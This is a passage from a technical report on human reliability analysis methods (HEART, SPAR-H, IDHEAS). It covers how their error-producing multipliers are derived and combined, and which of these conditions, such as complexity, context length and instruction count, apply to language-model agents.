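A ninth type, with a value of 0.03, covers tasks that fit none of these descriptions.

The analyst then looks for error-producing conditions (EPCs). HEART has 38, each with a maximum multiplier, which is the most that the condition can raise the error probability. They include:

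| Error-producing condition | Maximum multiplier |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation that is important but rare or new | 17 |
| Too little time to detect and correct errors | 11 |
| Signals that are hard to pick out from noise | 10 |
| No obvious way to reverse an unintended action | 8 |
| Need to unlearn one technique and apply an opposite one | 6 |
| Mismatch between perceived and real risk | 4 |
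| Poor or ambiguous feedback from the system | 4 |
| Inexperienced operator | 3 |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 |
| Conflict between immediate and long-term objectives | 2.5 |
| Low morale | 1.2 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 |

Conditions seldom apply in full, so the analyst also judges what proportion of the maximum effect is present, from 0 to 1. The formula is:

HEP = nominal value × [(M₁ − 1) × P₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × P₂ + 1] × …

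Here M is the maximum multiplier of a condition and P is its assessed proportion. The bracket equals 1 when P is 0, so the condition has no effect, and rises to M when P is 1. No bracket can fall below 1, so unusually good conditions cannot reduce the error probability below its nominal value in HEART.

The standard example concerns a plant operator who has to isolate a bypass route by following a procedure. The operator is fairly inexperienced, usually does the job in a different way from the procedure, and doesn't realise how dangerous that is. Managers want to keep the plant running although it badly needs maintenance, and there are rumours that it will close. The task is type F, so the calculation starts at 0.003:

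| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Assessed proportion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8 |
| Opposite technique | 6 | 1.0 | (6 − 1) × 1.0 + 1 = 6.0 |
| Misperceived risk | 4 | 0.8 | (4 − 1) × 0.8 + 1 = 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | (2.5 − 1) × 0.8 + 1 = 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | (1.2 − 1) × 0.6 + 1 = 1.12 |

The five effects multiply to about 90.5, which raises the probability of failure from 0.003 to about 0.27. An operator in these conditions would fail more than one time in four, compared with three times in 1,000 in good conditions.

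The table can also help the plant decide what to fix first. If the way operators already work is safe, rewriting the procedure to match it would remove the factor of 6 and reduce the error probability to about 0.045. Restoring morale instead would reduce it only to about 0.24.

The proportions are the weakest part of the calculation. The analyst estimates them, usually with advice from people who know the plant, and HEART provides no way to measure whether a risk is 80 or 40 per cent misperceived. If a more optimistic analyst halved all five proportions, the result would be about 0.055, a fifth of the original figure.

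### SPAR-H

SPAR-H has only two task types, diagnosis and action, with nominal error probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 respectively. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, including the decision to act, and action is carrying out that decision, such as by pressing a button. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) advises analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out, because operators rarely act without some thought. The analyst calculates the two probabilities separately and adds them.

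Eight performance shaping factors then adjust each nominal value. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list the multipliers from the 2005 version. For diagnosis, the highest and lowest are:

| Factor | Highest multiplier | Lowest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10 (barely adequate) | 0.01 (far more than needed) |
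| Stress | 5 (extreme) | 1 |
| Complexity | 5 (high) | 0.1 (obvious diagnosis) |
| Experience and training | 10 (low) | 0.5 (high) |
| Procedures | 50 (not available) | 0.5 (based on symptoms) |
| Ergonomics and interface | 50 (missing or misleading) | 0.5 (good) |
| Fitness for duty | 5 (degraded) | 1 |
| Work processes | 2 (poor) | 0.8 (good) |

Symptom-based procedures tell operators how to respond to instrument readings, so they don't have to identify the accident first. If the time is inadequate or the operator is unfit for duty, the analyst skips the multiplication and sets the error probability to 1. The multipliers for action are mostly the same as those for diagnosis, but the multiplier for low experience is 3 instead of 10, and the one for poor work processes is 5 instead of 2.

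Analysts judge available time relative to the time required, so an hour is ample for a ten-minute job and inadequate for a two-hour one. A little stress can improve performance, and Whaley and colleagues count it as nominal. They tell analysts to adjust a factor only if it significantly affects performance in the case at hand. If there isn't enough information to judge, the factor stays at 1.

### Keeping the result below 1

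Suppose a crew has to diagnose a highly complex fault with incomplete procedures. The multipliers for these conditions are 5 and 20, so the error probability is 0.01 × 5 × 20 = 1, or certain failure. If the crew is also under high stress, which has a multiplier of 2, the formula gives 2, but a probability can't be greater than 1. Multiplying 0.01 by all the highest values in the table would give 625,000.

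The 2005 manual therefore has a correction for cases with three or more factors that make performance worse:

HEP = (N × C) ÷ [N × (C − 1) + 1]

N is the nominal value and C is the product of all the multipliers. In the example C is 200, so the corrected error probability is 2 ÷ (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 2 ÷ 2.99, or about 0.67.

The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. A nominal value of 0.01 means one error for every 99 successes. Multiplying the odds by 200 gives 200 errors for every 99 successes, and 200 ÷ 299 is again 0.67. However high the odds rise, the probability stays below 1. For small probabilities, the formula gives nearly the same answer as the simple product. With an N of 0.001 and a C of 10, the simple product is 0.01 and the corrected figure is 0.0099.

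Because the correction applies only when at least three factors are negative, adding a negative factor can lower the estimated probability of failure. For the crew in the example, the estimate is 1 with two negative factors, but adding stress triggers the correction and lowers the estimate to 0.67. If the analyst used the correction in both cases, the estimate would rise from 0.50 to 0.67, as it should. HEART has no such correction. For a type B task under the five conditions in the earlier example, its formula gives 23.5, which the analyst has to treat as a probability of 1.

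### Where the multipliers came from

The SPAR-H multipliers look like measurements of how much each condition matters, but most of them are ratios between entries in THERP's tables. For available time, Boring and Blackman trace them to THERP's values for diagnosing an abnormal event in the control room:

| Time for diagnosis in THERP | Error probability | SPAR-H level | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
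| 1 minute | 1 | Inadequate | none (certain failure) |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 | Barely adequate | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | Nominal | 1 |
| 1 hour | 0.001 | Extra | 0.1 |
| 1 day | 0.0001 | Expansive | 0.01 |

The developers took the 30-minute value as nominal and divided the others by it. They derived the complexity multipliers similarly from THERP's error probabilities for simultaneous alarms, which are 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six. Four alarms became "moderately complex", with a multiplier of 2, and six became "highly complex", with a multiplier of 5. The number of alarms is only one aspect of complexity, but an analyst may apply the same multipliers to a fault with a single alarm and several possible causes.

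Matching a factor to a different entry could change its multiplier greatly. The first version of the method, from 1995, gave missing procedures a multiplier of 10, although the matching THERP entry implied only a doubling of errors. By 2005 the developers had matched missing procedures to another entry, and the multiplier was 50.

THERP had no suitable values for some factors. The developers first assigned a deliberately pessimistic multiplier of 25 to an operator who was unfit for duty. They chose 10 for poor teamwork because they thought its effect would resemble that of poor training. They later revised these factors using values from HEART and Hollnagel's CREAM. The multipliers below 1 for good conditions came mainly from expert judgement, since THERP did not credit such conditions.

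Extreme stress is especially hard to study because researchers can't ethically make people fear for their lives. In THERP, the error probability for diagnosis under extreme stress is 0.25. SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 gives 0.05, which Boring and Blackman describe as a balance between crediting the operator and acknowledging the risk.

Most of THERP's values were extrapolations or judgements, so dividing one by another doesn't produce a measurement. HEART has a more direct link to experiments, because Williams drew on published human factors research. However, the full data behind his multipliers have never been published, so other researchers can't check them individually.

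### The NRC's human error data

The NRC has tried to improve this evidence through its Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra warn in a draft of the project's data report, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, that many older methods lack a strong basis in data and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions. They collected expert judgements and error data from plant operations, simulators, other industries and published experiments.

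The draft sorts the data into 27 tables. The first 20 each cover one factor, such as task complexity, noise, staffing or mental fatigue. Others cover the lowest error rates people achieve, the combined effects of several factors, the time tasks take, dependence and recovery. The NRC released the latest edition, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January 2025. A companion volume, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025), followed in July.

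*Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018), a presentation on the project, describes the ideal data. The same people would repeat the same task thousands of times in an identical context, and researchers would do this for every possible context. Existing data come from many fields and vary in format and level of detail.

An experiment can produce a useful multiplier if it measures error rates with and without a condition. Suppose people in a laboratory make errors in 2 per cent of attempts when they work undisturbed and 6 per cent when the experimenter interrupts them. The multiplier for interruptions is then 3. Laboratory error rates are usually much higher than those in real operations, but if the laboratory raises both rates by the same factor, their ratio doesn't change. This reasoning fails when tasks are very hard. If people make errors in 20 per cent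 of attempts without the condition, it can't multiply their error rate by more than 5, even if it would have a tenfold effect on a routine job.

Simulators are closer to real work. In *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) used two sets of simulator data to study self-checking, checking by colleagues, and automation. One set came from 165 training sessions between 2017 and 2019, in which licensed Korean operators dealt with simulated accidents and malfunctions. The other came mainly from briefly trained students, who are easier to recruit, using simplified simulators. Neither group faced a real accident, so simulator data probably reveal more about procedures and displays than about extreme stress.

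The NRC uses the IDHEAS data to set the error probabilities and weights in IDHEAS-ECA, its newer method for assessing events at plants. It has been exploring a move from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA.

### Overlapping factors

Even if every multiplier were accurate on its own, multiplying them could give the wrong answer. For example, a crew may be short of time because the task is complex. An analyst who rated complexity as high and time as barely adequate would multiply 0.01 by 5 and by 10 to get 0.5. Counting only the lack of time would give 0.1. Whaley and colleagues call this double counting and advise the analyst to decide which factor is the main difficulty. It may be time if the crew has only five minutes to act, and it is probably complexity if they face several malfunctions and contradictory readings. The analyst should apply both multipliers only if each factor would be a problem without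 the other.

HEART has a similar problem because its task types already include some conditions. Type B assumes that there are no procedures or supervision, and its nominal value is nearly 90 times that of type F. An analyst who chose type B and then added the condition "little or no independent checking" would probably be counting the same weakness twice.

Careful definitions don't remove the problem entirely, because one condition can cause another. Stress often results from lack of time, complexity or poor procedures. In an invented example, stress doubles the error probability, and lack of time alone multiplies it by 5. Researchers compare operators who are short of time with operators who are not, but everyone in the first group is also stressed. They find a tenfold difference and attribute it all to lack of time. An analyst who then multiplies by 10 for lack of time and by 2 for stress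 gets 20, when the true figure is 10.

Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, argues that factors depend on each other in almost every set that HRA methods use, yet few methods account for this dependence. She first reorganised the factors to minimise overlap between their definitions, so that any remaining correlation between two factors was more likely to reflect a real connection than two names for the same thing. She then used records of events at nuclear plants to find which factors tended to occur together.

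Groth represented the connections as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each factor to the factors it influences. Each factor has a table of probabilities that depend on the factors pointing to it. If an analyst enters that a plant's training is poor, the network updates the probability that operators lack the necessary knowledge, so the analyst doesn't have to penalise training and knowledge as if they were unrelated.

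Groth also looked for "error contexts", combinations of factors that raise the error probability more than the same factors would separately. If such combinations are common, multiplying their separate effects could underestimate some risks, whereas double counting overestimates them. Groth had limited data and considers the procedure for building the network more important than the networks she built. Records of past events can show that two conditions often occur together, but this alone doesn't establish that one causes the other.

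### Adding instead of multiplying

Developers of HRA methods don't strongly defend multiplying the factors. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with eight developers and researchers, conducted for the NRC. They generally described their methods' formulas as historical convention, and all but one of the developers thought the factors probably depended on each other. The SPAR-H manual acknowledges that nobody knows how far its eight factors are independent.

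One alternative is to add the effects. Each condition contributes its multiplier minus 1, and the total multiplier is 1 plus the sum of these contributions. For the HEART example, this gives 1 + 0.8 + 5 + 2.4 + 1.2 + 0.12 = 10.52, instead of 90.5. The error probability would be about 0.03 instead of 0.27, an almost ninefold difference that comes only from the choice of formula.

IDHEAS-ECA combines most of its factors by addition. Three basic factors determine a starting error probability: task complexity, familiarity with the scenario, and the availability and reliability of information. The analyst then adds the weights of up to 17 other factors, multiplies the starting probability by the total, and divides the result by a recovery factor.

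Baweja and colleagues found that papers comparing addition with multiplication seemed to favour addition, but they did not consider the question settled. Like multiplication, addition assumes that each condition has the same effect whatever the others are. It produces smaller totals, which may compensate for double counting, but it can't represent one of Groth's error contexts any better than multiplication can. Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments that vary three factors at a time. Until those data exist, an analyst could calculate the result both ways and treat a large difference as a warning that the result depends on the formula.

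### Task, equipment, organisation and person

Sorting the factors by what they describe makes it easier to see which ones depend on the operator being human:

| Group | SPAR-H factors | Examples from HEART |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Available time, complexity | Too little time to correct errors |
| Equipment | Ergonomics and interface | Poor feedback, signals hidden by noise, no way to reverse an action |
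| Organisation | Procedures, work processes | Little independent checking, conflicting objectives |
| Person | Stress, experience and training, fitness for duty | Inexperience, misperceived risk, low morale, disrupted sleep |

Groth uses six groups instead of four. She separates teams from the wider organisation and adds a group for stressors, such as how urgent the operator thinks the situation is. The table groups teamwork with the organisation and stressors with the person.

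Some of the SPAR-H factors belong in more than one group. "Experience and training" combines the training an organisation provides with the knowledge an operator has, which Groth lists separately. An operator may have been trained well and forgotten most of it. "Stress" includes heat and noise, which are features of the workplace, and the operator's reaction to them.

Other conditions exist only as a mismatch between a task and the people doing it. Unfamiliarity, the condition with HEART's highest multiplier, is one example, because an alarm that one crew has never encountered may be routine for another. Having to unlearn a technique is another, because it is a problem only for someone who has learned it.

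A condition's group also doesn't determine who can remedy it. In the HEART example, inexperience, misperceived risk and low morale all describe the operator, but the managers could have provided training, explained the danger and dealt with the rumours of closure.

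## Which conditions raise a machine operator's error rate

To apply these factors to a machine operator, an analyst can take them one at a time and ask whether changing that condition alone would change the machine's error rate. For a language-model agent, the main conditions in SPAR-H and HEART compare as follows:

| Condition in human methods | Closest condition for an agent | Does it carry over? |
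|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Complexity of the task | Yes |
| Unclear or missing procedures | Ambiguous or missing instructions | Yes |
| Conflicting objectives | Conflicting instructions | Yes |
| Poor feedback | No test or error message | Yes |
| Poor interface | Unsuitable tools or data formats | Yes, but different features matter |
| Lack of experience and training | Gaps in training data or in the context | In name only |
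| Lack of time | Limit on computation | In name only |
| Stress | Urgent or alarming wording | In name only |
| Fatigue, disrupted sleep, time of day | None known | No |
| Low morale | None known | No |

Some conditions that affect language models' error rates, such as the length of the text they receive, have no entry in HEART or SPAR-H.

### Conditions of the task

An ambiguous instruction can mislead any operator, human or machine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on methods for investigating human error to list the conditions behind harmful incidents. Many of them resemble the conditions in HEART: requests with more than one reading, conflicting goals, tools that fail or don't report their errors, and incomplete instructions for using a tool. In one example, a customer-support agent normally looks up a customer's past orders, but gives generic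 advice when the database limits the number of requests. Investigators can use the list to decide where to look, but it doesn't include effect sizes.

METR's data provide a multiplier for task length, which is one aspect of complexity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope of its success curves at roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent that fails 10 per cent of ten-minute tasks would fail about 17 per cent of twenty-minute ones.

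However, that multiplier is an average over tasks of very different lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and used the data to determine how difficulty rises with the time a human needs. Difficulty for AI systems hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily outside that range. Lengthening a task from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for an agent than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

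Poor feedback appears to hinder agents as it does people. In METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) noticed that agents often couldn't tell whether a solution was correct without a test or an answer checker. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required agents to work out a hidden function when every probe was costly. These observations come from reading records of runs, not from an experiment that removed the feedback from an otherwise identical task.

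The interface also affects the performance of both kinds of operator. A graphical display usually helps a human, but a language model may do better with the same information as text. METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen than for its usual software and research tasks, and attributes this partly to poor perception.

### METR's messiness factors

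Kwa and colleagues also compiled a ready-made list of conditions that might make real work harder for agents than test tasks. They call these 16 conditions "messiness" factors. Sorted by what they describe, the factors are:

| What the factors describe | Factors |
|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | The task uses up a limited resource, such as a fixed number of guesses; the agent can't easily return to the starting state; an irreversible mistake is fairly likely |
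| Surroundings | The environment changes even if the agent does nothing; it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused; an opponent exploits weaknesses; the agent must coordinate with others, or run several processes, in real time |
| Goal and feedback | The scoring is not purely automatic; the scoring rules are partly hidden; the result must serve an unstated purpose; the agent has no ready means of checking its answer |
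| Kind of work | The task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it; it requires seeking information; the situation is novel; the agent must modify itself or its tools; the agent must improve its own general performance |

Several of the factors in the messiness score resemble HEART's error-producing conditions, including unfamiliarity, poor feedback and actions that the operator can't reverse. Unlike HEART, the score only counts how many factors are present.

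Two contractors and a researcher scored METR's longer tasks for messiness. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After they accounted for task length, each additional point lowered the average success rate by roughly 8.1 per cent, and messiness explained about a quarter of the remaining variation. Agents had improved about equally on messier and cleaner tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups.

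The researchers chose the factors partly because they expected them to be hard for the models of the time. The list therefore probably overstates the effect of messiness and may fit later models less well.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports a follow-up analysis of four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on METR's tasks. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated each task on about 25 factors, such as whether the agent can easily check its score, whether it can undo mistakes, and whether the task resembles its training. Only one of the factors chosen in advance for testing, whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant and appeared on only one of three measures.

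This result doesn't show that the other factors are harmless. All the tasks were software tasks that a program could score, the ratings were mostly yes or no, and tasks that differ in one factor usually differ in others too. A better test would change one condition and keep the rest of the task the same.

### Training, time and stress

People become more skilled with practice, but an agent handles its hundredth refund with no more skill than its first unless the software adds notes from earlier cases to its context or the developer trains a new version.

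Experience also includes both general knowledge and knowledge of a particular system, and a machine can have one without the other. Kwa and colleagues gave real programming jobs from METR's own software to outside contractors and to AI agents. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the software, often because they didn't know the tools. The agents knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the software. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took the maintainers less than five minutes, yet the agents failed it in all 30 attempts. SPAR-H's single rating for experience and training would not distinguish an agent that lacks general knowledge from one that lacks knowledge of the particular system.

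Lack of time makes people skip checks and settle for an early explanation. A deadline affects a language model only if it limits computation, for example by capping the length of the reasoning trace, or if the prompt mentions it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) suggests how large the effect of computation can be. Models had to identify one biased button after 2 to 15 rounds of sampling, with a 25 per cent chance of guessing correctly. With extended reasoning, their success rate rose by an average of 40 percentage points as evidence accumulated, 37 points more than for models that answered without it.

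More computation helps only up to a point. In the METR study, all the models did better with larger budgets, but most stopped improving long before they reached the limit. SPAR-H divides the probability of a wrong diagnosis by 100 when people have far more time than they need, but METR's results don't support an equivalent reduction for a machine.

Stress in people involves the body as well as the situation. A model receives only the text that describes the situation, so the closest equivalent is wording such as "a patient will die unless you answer at once". A developer can measure the effect of that sentence by running the same task with and without it. Any change in the error rate is due to the wording, though the effect may differ in size or direction in another model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use "stress" in the engineer's sense, for anything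 that pushes a system towards failure, such as altered requests or changes to the documents it searches. That usage is reasonable, but a catalogue should list these conditions under a different name from an operator's fear.

### Fatigue, body clocks and morale

A language model's parameters, the numbers set by training, don't change while it works. It also has no body clock and doesn't need sleep, so given the same input, it is no more likely to make an error in the tenth hour of a shift than in the first.

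Even so, an agent's accuracy can decline over a long session in a way that looks like fatigue. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes the SEQUOR experiment, in which models had to keep following a constraint, such as a writing style, through a 50-turn conversation. Accuracy fell by more than 11 per cent with one constraint and by more than 38 per cent with several. The language model that scored the answers rejected 11.5 per cent of the correct ones, so the smaller decline is uncertain. Replacing a constraint partway through restored the initial accuracy, but it then fell faster.

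Another look-alike appears in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), which used a human memory test where the model had to compare each letter with the one two places earlier. One model drifted towards comparing each letter with the previous one instead. The drift became stronger when the researchers filled the model's history with answers of that kind, which suggests that the model was continuing its own errors.

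The distinction affects the choice of remedy. An eight-hour break would not help an agent that resumes with the same context, but clearing the context might restore its accuracy immediately.

Time of day could still affect a machine through its equipment. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that the number of requests a server is handling can slightly alter a model's calculations, even at settings meant to remove randomness. If an agent made more errors at busy hours, the analyst should examine the servers rather than shift patterns. Morale has no known counterpart either. A rumour that the plant will close can reach a model only as text, so any effect would again come from the wording.

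### Length of the context

Long inputs can make a language model less accurate. One possible reason is that the model fails to find the relevant facts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate this failure from the effect of length itself.

Researchers took short problems that models usually solve and inserted irrelevant essays between the facts and the question. Separately, they asked each model to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems extended to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2 per cent. On an even simpler task, adding three numbers from a list of 50, it had lost more than half of its initial accuracy by the time the input reached about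 7,000 tokens.

Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, which contains nothing to distract the model. Larger models gave mixed results. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still got every sum right, but its school mathematics score fell 7 points from 87.8 per cent. A Gemini model's mathematics score rose 6 points, while Claude 3.5's general-knowledge score fell 68 points from 82.2 per cent. Asking GPT-4o to repeat the relevant facts before answering improved its results by up to 4 per cent on a separate set of long-context tasks.

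Newer models can handle much longer inputs, at least when they only have to find a fact. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, invented a universe of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures so that no model could know the answers from training. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered 98 to 100 per cent of the factual questions correctly at every length up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5's accuracy fell to between 67 and 87 per cent, depending on the format of the text.

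These models therefore still have the problem, but at longer inputs. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, though the loss varied widely. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, finding facts was also the part of the work that did not get worse, so near-perfect recall doesn't guarantee good reasoning over the same text.

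The position of a fact in the input used to matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues, whose results Kutomanov summarises, found that models answered best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end. GPT-3.5 answered 56.1 per cent of questions correctly with no documents, and did worse when the relevant document was in the middle. Eliav placed facts near the beginning, middle and end of the text and found almost perfect recall up to 64,000 tokens, so position can't have had much effect up to that length.

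A long context also changes which errors a model makes. In the study of 26 models, Llama 3.3 70B invented answers about things absent from the documents 42 per cent of the time at its shorter context length and 54 per cent at 128,000 tokens. The models Eliav tested never invented an answer in 5,760 such questions, but they refused to answer more often as the context grew. When a question contained a false claim, Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from zero at 2,000 tokens to 90 per cent at 128,000. An analyst who recorded only a general error rate for long contexts would miss this difference, which matters because a false answer and a refusal have very different consequences.

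### Number of simultaneous instructions

Eliav also asked the models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules governed the essay's structure, such as its number of paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table shows how often a response obeyed all of them, averaged over 160 responses for each model and number of rules:

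| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Part of this decline occurs simply because there are more rules to break. A model that broke each rule 1 per cent of the time, independently, would follow all of 10 rules in 90 per cent of essays but all of 80 rules in only 45 per cent. Converting the figures to errors per rule helps the analyst find out whether additional rules make each one harder to follow. If errors were independent, Sonnet 5's results would imply an error probability of about 0.6 per cent per rule with 10 rules, 1.4 per cent with 20 and 3.5 per cent with 40. The probability would be about 5.5 times as high with 40 rules as with 10.

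That multiplier may reflect more than the number of rules. Kutomanov objects that rules for the same text interfere with each other, so adding rules makes the task itself harder. For instance, a word limit is harder to meet when the essay must also include dozens of given words. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) contains an extreme case from programming. Claude 3.5 obeyed a limit on line length 97 per cent of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2 per cent of the time when five other rules applied. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 99 and 20 per cent.

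Kutomanov's own test avoids this interference. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so following one rule doesn't make another harder to satisfy. A program scores every occurrence separately. In 2,958 requests, which contained 642,430 opportunities for error, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules before its error probability exceeded 5 per cent. The number fell to 18 or 19 when the text had the highest possible density of words to replace.

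GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so the result is useful mainly for its method. The method measures errors per opportunity, as the definition of HEP requires, and separates the number of rules from the difficulty of the task. Eliav's results show that the problem persists in recent models, but nobody has run the same test on successive generations, so it is unknown how much the problem has shrunk.

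### Wording, format and placement

Two instructions with the same meaning can produce different error rates. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times as written and also with five paraphrases. In other runs, they made tools fail with 20 per cent probability, or changed the names and formats of the tools' data.

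Most models performed nearly as well with faulty tools and altered formats as without them, but paraphrasing, which a human clerk might hardly notice, reduced the success of many models. The latest models generally handled paraphrasing a little better. An analyst who borrowed SPAR-H's priorities might have concentrated on the tools and overlooked the wording.

These robustness scores are ratios of success rates, not error multipliers, so the same score can represent a more serious problem for a reliable agent than for an unreliable one. Suppose paraphrasing gives a score of 0.95. An agent that originally succeeded 98 per cent of the time now succeeds 93.1 per cent of the time, so its error probability has risen from 2 to 6.9 per cent, a factor of about 3.5. If the agent originally succeeded 60 per cent of the time, its error probability has risen only from 40 to 43 per cent.

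Eliav compared four formats for writing rules: plain text, prose, a table, and text with headings and bullet points. No format was reliably the best. Switching between plain text and headings with bullets usually changed the share of rules a model obeyed by about two percentage points or less. But when Gemini 3.5 Flash had to follow 40 rules, writing them as prose instead of plain text lowered the share it obeyed by 18 points, while the other models' results hardly changed.

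The placement of the rules also mattered. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7 points, and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5's.

### How common the right answer is

A language model learns to predict text, so it might do better when the correct output is likely text, even if the task has only one right answer. McCoy and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper known as "Embers of Autoregression". As *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, they asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13 per cent when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

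The cipher works the same way for both kinds of message, so the tasks would be equally complex by the usual measures, but the odds of an error were about seven times higher for the unlikely answers. This condition is related to the strong-but-wrong errors on altered puzzles, but it can arise without a familiar problem that misleads the model, as long as the correct answer is improbable text.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and its figures shouldn't be applied to current models. The follow-up on METR's tasks found no clear effect of similarity to a model's training, although its author still believes that similarity matters. That test rated whole tasks as similar or not, while McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer and kept the procedure the same. Repeating the cipher test on a current model would better show whether the effect has shrunk. For an agent at work, the same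 test might compare its errors in copying ordinary customer names and very unusual ones.

### Testing whether two effects multiply

Dividing the error rate with a condition by the error rate without it gives the condition's multiplier. To find out how two conditions combine, a developer needs a factorial experiment, which tests the machine with neither condition, with each one alone, and with both together.

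In an invented example, an agent decides on refund requests for a shop. The developer gives it either 5 relevant rules or the same 5 plus 35 that never apply. The developer also presents each request either by itself or after 100,000 tokens of old correspondence. Neither change affects the correct decision. The developer randomly assigns 4,000 different requests, 1,000 to each combination, and runs each one once. These are the invented results:

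| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rules | 20 errors (2%) | 60 errors (6%) |
| 40 rules | 80 errors (8%) | 160 errors (16%) |

By itself, the long context multiplies the error rate by 3, and the extra rules multiply it by 4. The possible ways of combining them make different predictions for both conditions together:

| Method | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|
| Multiply the effects | 2% × 3 × 4 = 24% |
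| Multiply the odds | 21% |
| Add the effects | 2% × (1 + 2 + 3) = 12% |
| Measured | 16% |

The measured rate is two-thirds of what multiplication predicts, but chance could account for the difference. An approximate standard error for the logarithm of this ratio is:

√[(1/20 − 1/1,000) + (1/60 − 1/1,000) + (1/80 − 1/1,000) + (1/160 − 1/1,000)] ≈ 0.285

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is therefore about 0.38 to 1.17. It includes 1, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the effects multiply. There is evidence against the effects adding, because the measured rate is 4 percentage points above the additive prediction, with an interval of about 0.7 to 7.3 points.

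Most of the uncertainty comes from the combination with only 20 errors. If the developer ran 10,000 requests for that combination and the error rates stayed the same, the interval would narrow to between 0.46 and 0.97, which excludes 1. That would take 13,000 requests in total, compared with 40,000 for running 10,000 in all four combinations.

If the effects don't multiply, the analyst can enter the measured 16 per cent directly in the event tree whenever both conditions apply. A result below the product may mean that both conditions cause errors on many of the same requests. It can't be due to the double counting that affects human data, because the developer assigned the conditions at random.

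Eliav's results include a real case in which a fixed multiplier for plain text would fail, because the format's effect depended on length. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled at least 98 per cent of facts in every format. At 128,000 tokens, it recalled 38 per cent from plain text and 82 to 87 per cent from the other formats. Each percentage rests on only 20 questions, which the model answered three times, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

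### Why a human multiplier can't be copied

Poor labels belong in any list of human factors, but they can affect a machine differently. In one METR experiment, people and OpenAI's o1 had to find a fact in a collection of research documents. Kwa and colleagues replaced the names of files and folders with random numbers and uninformative names such as "my_file", and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34 to 50 per cent.

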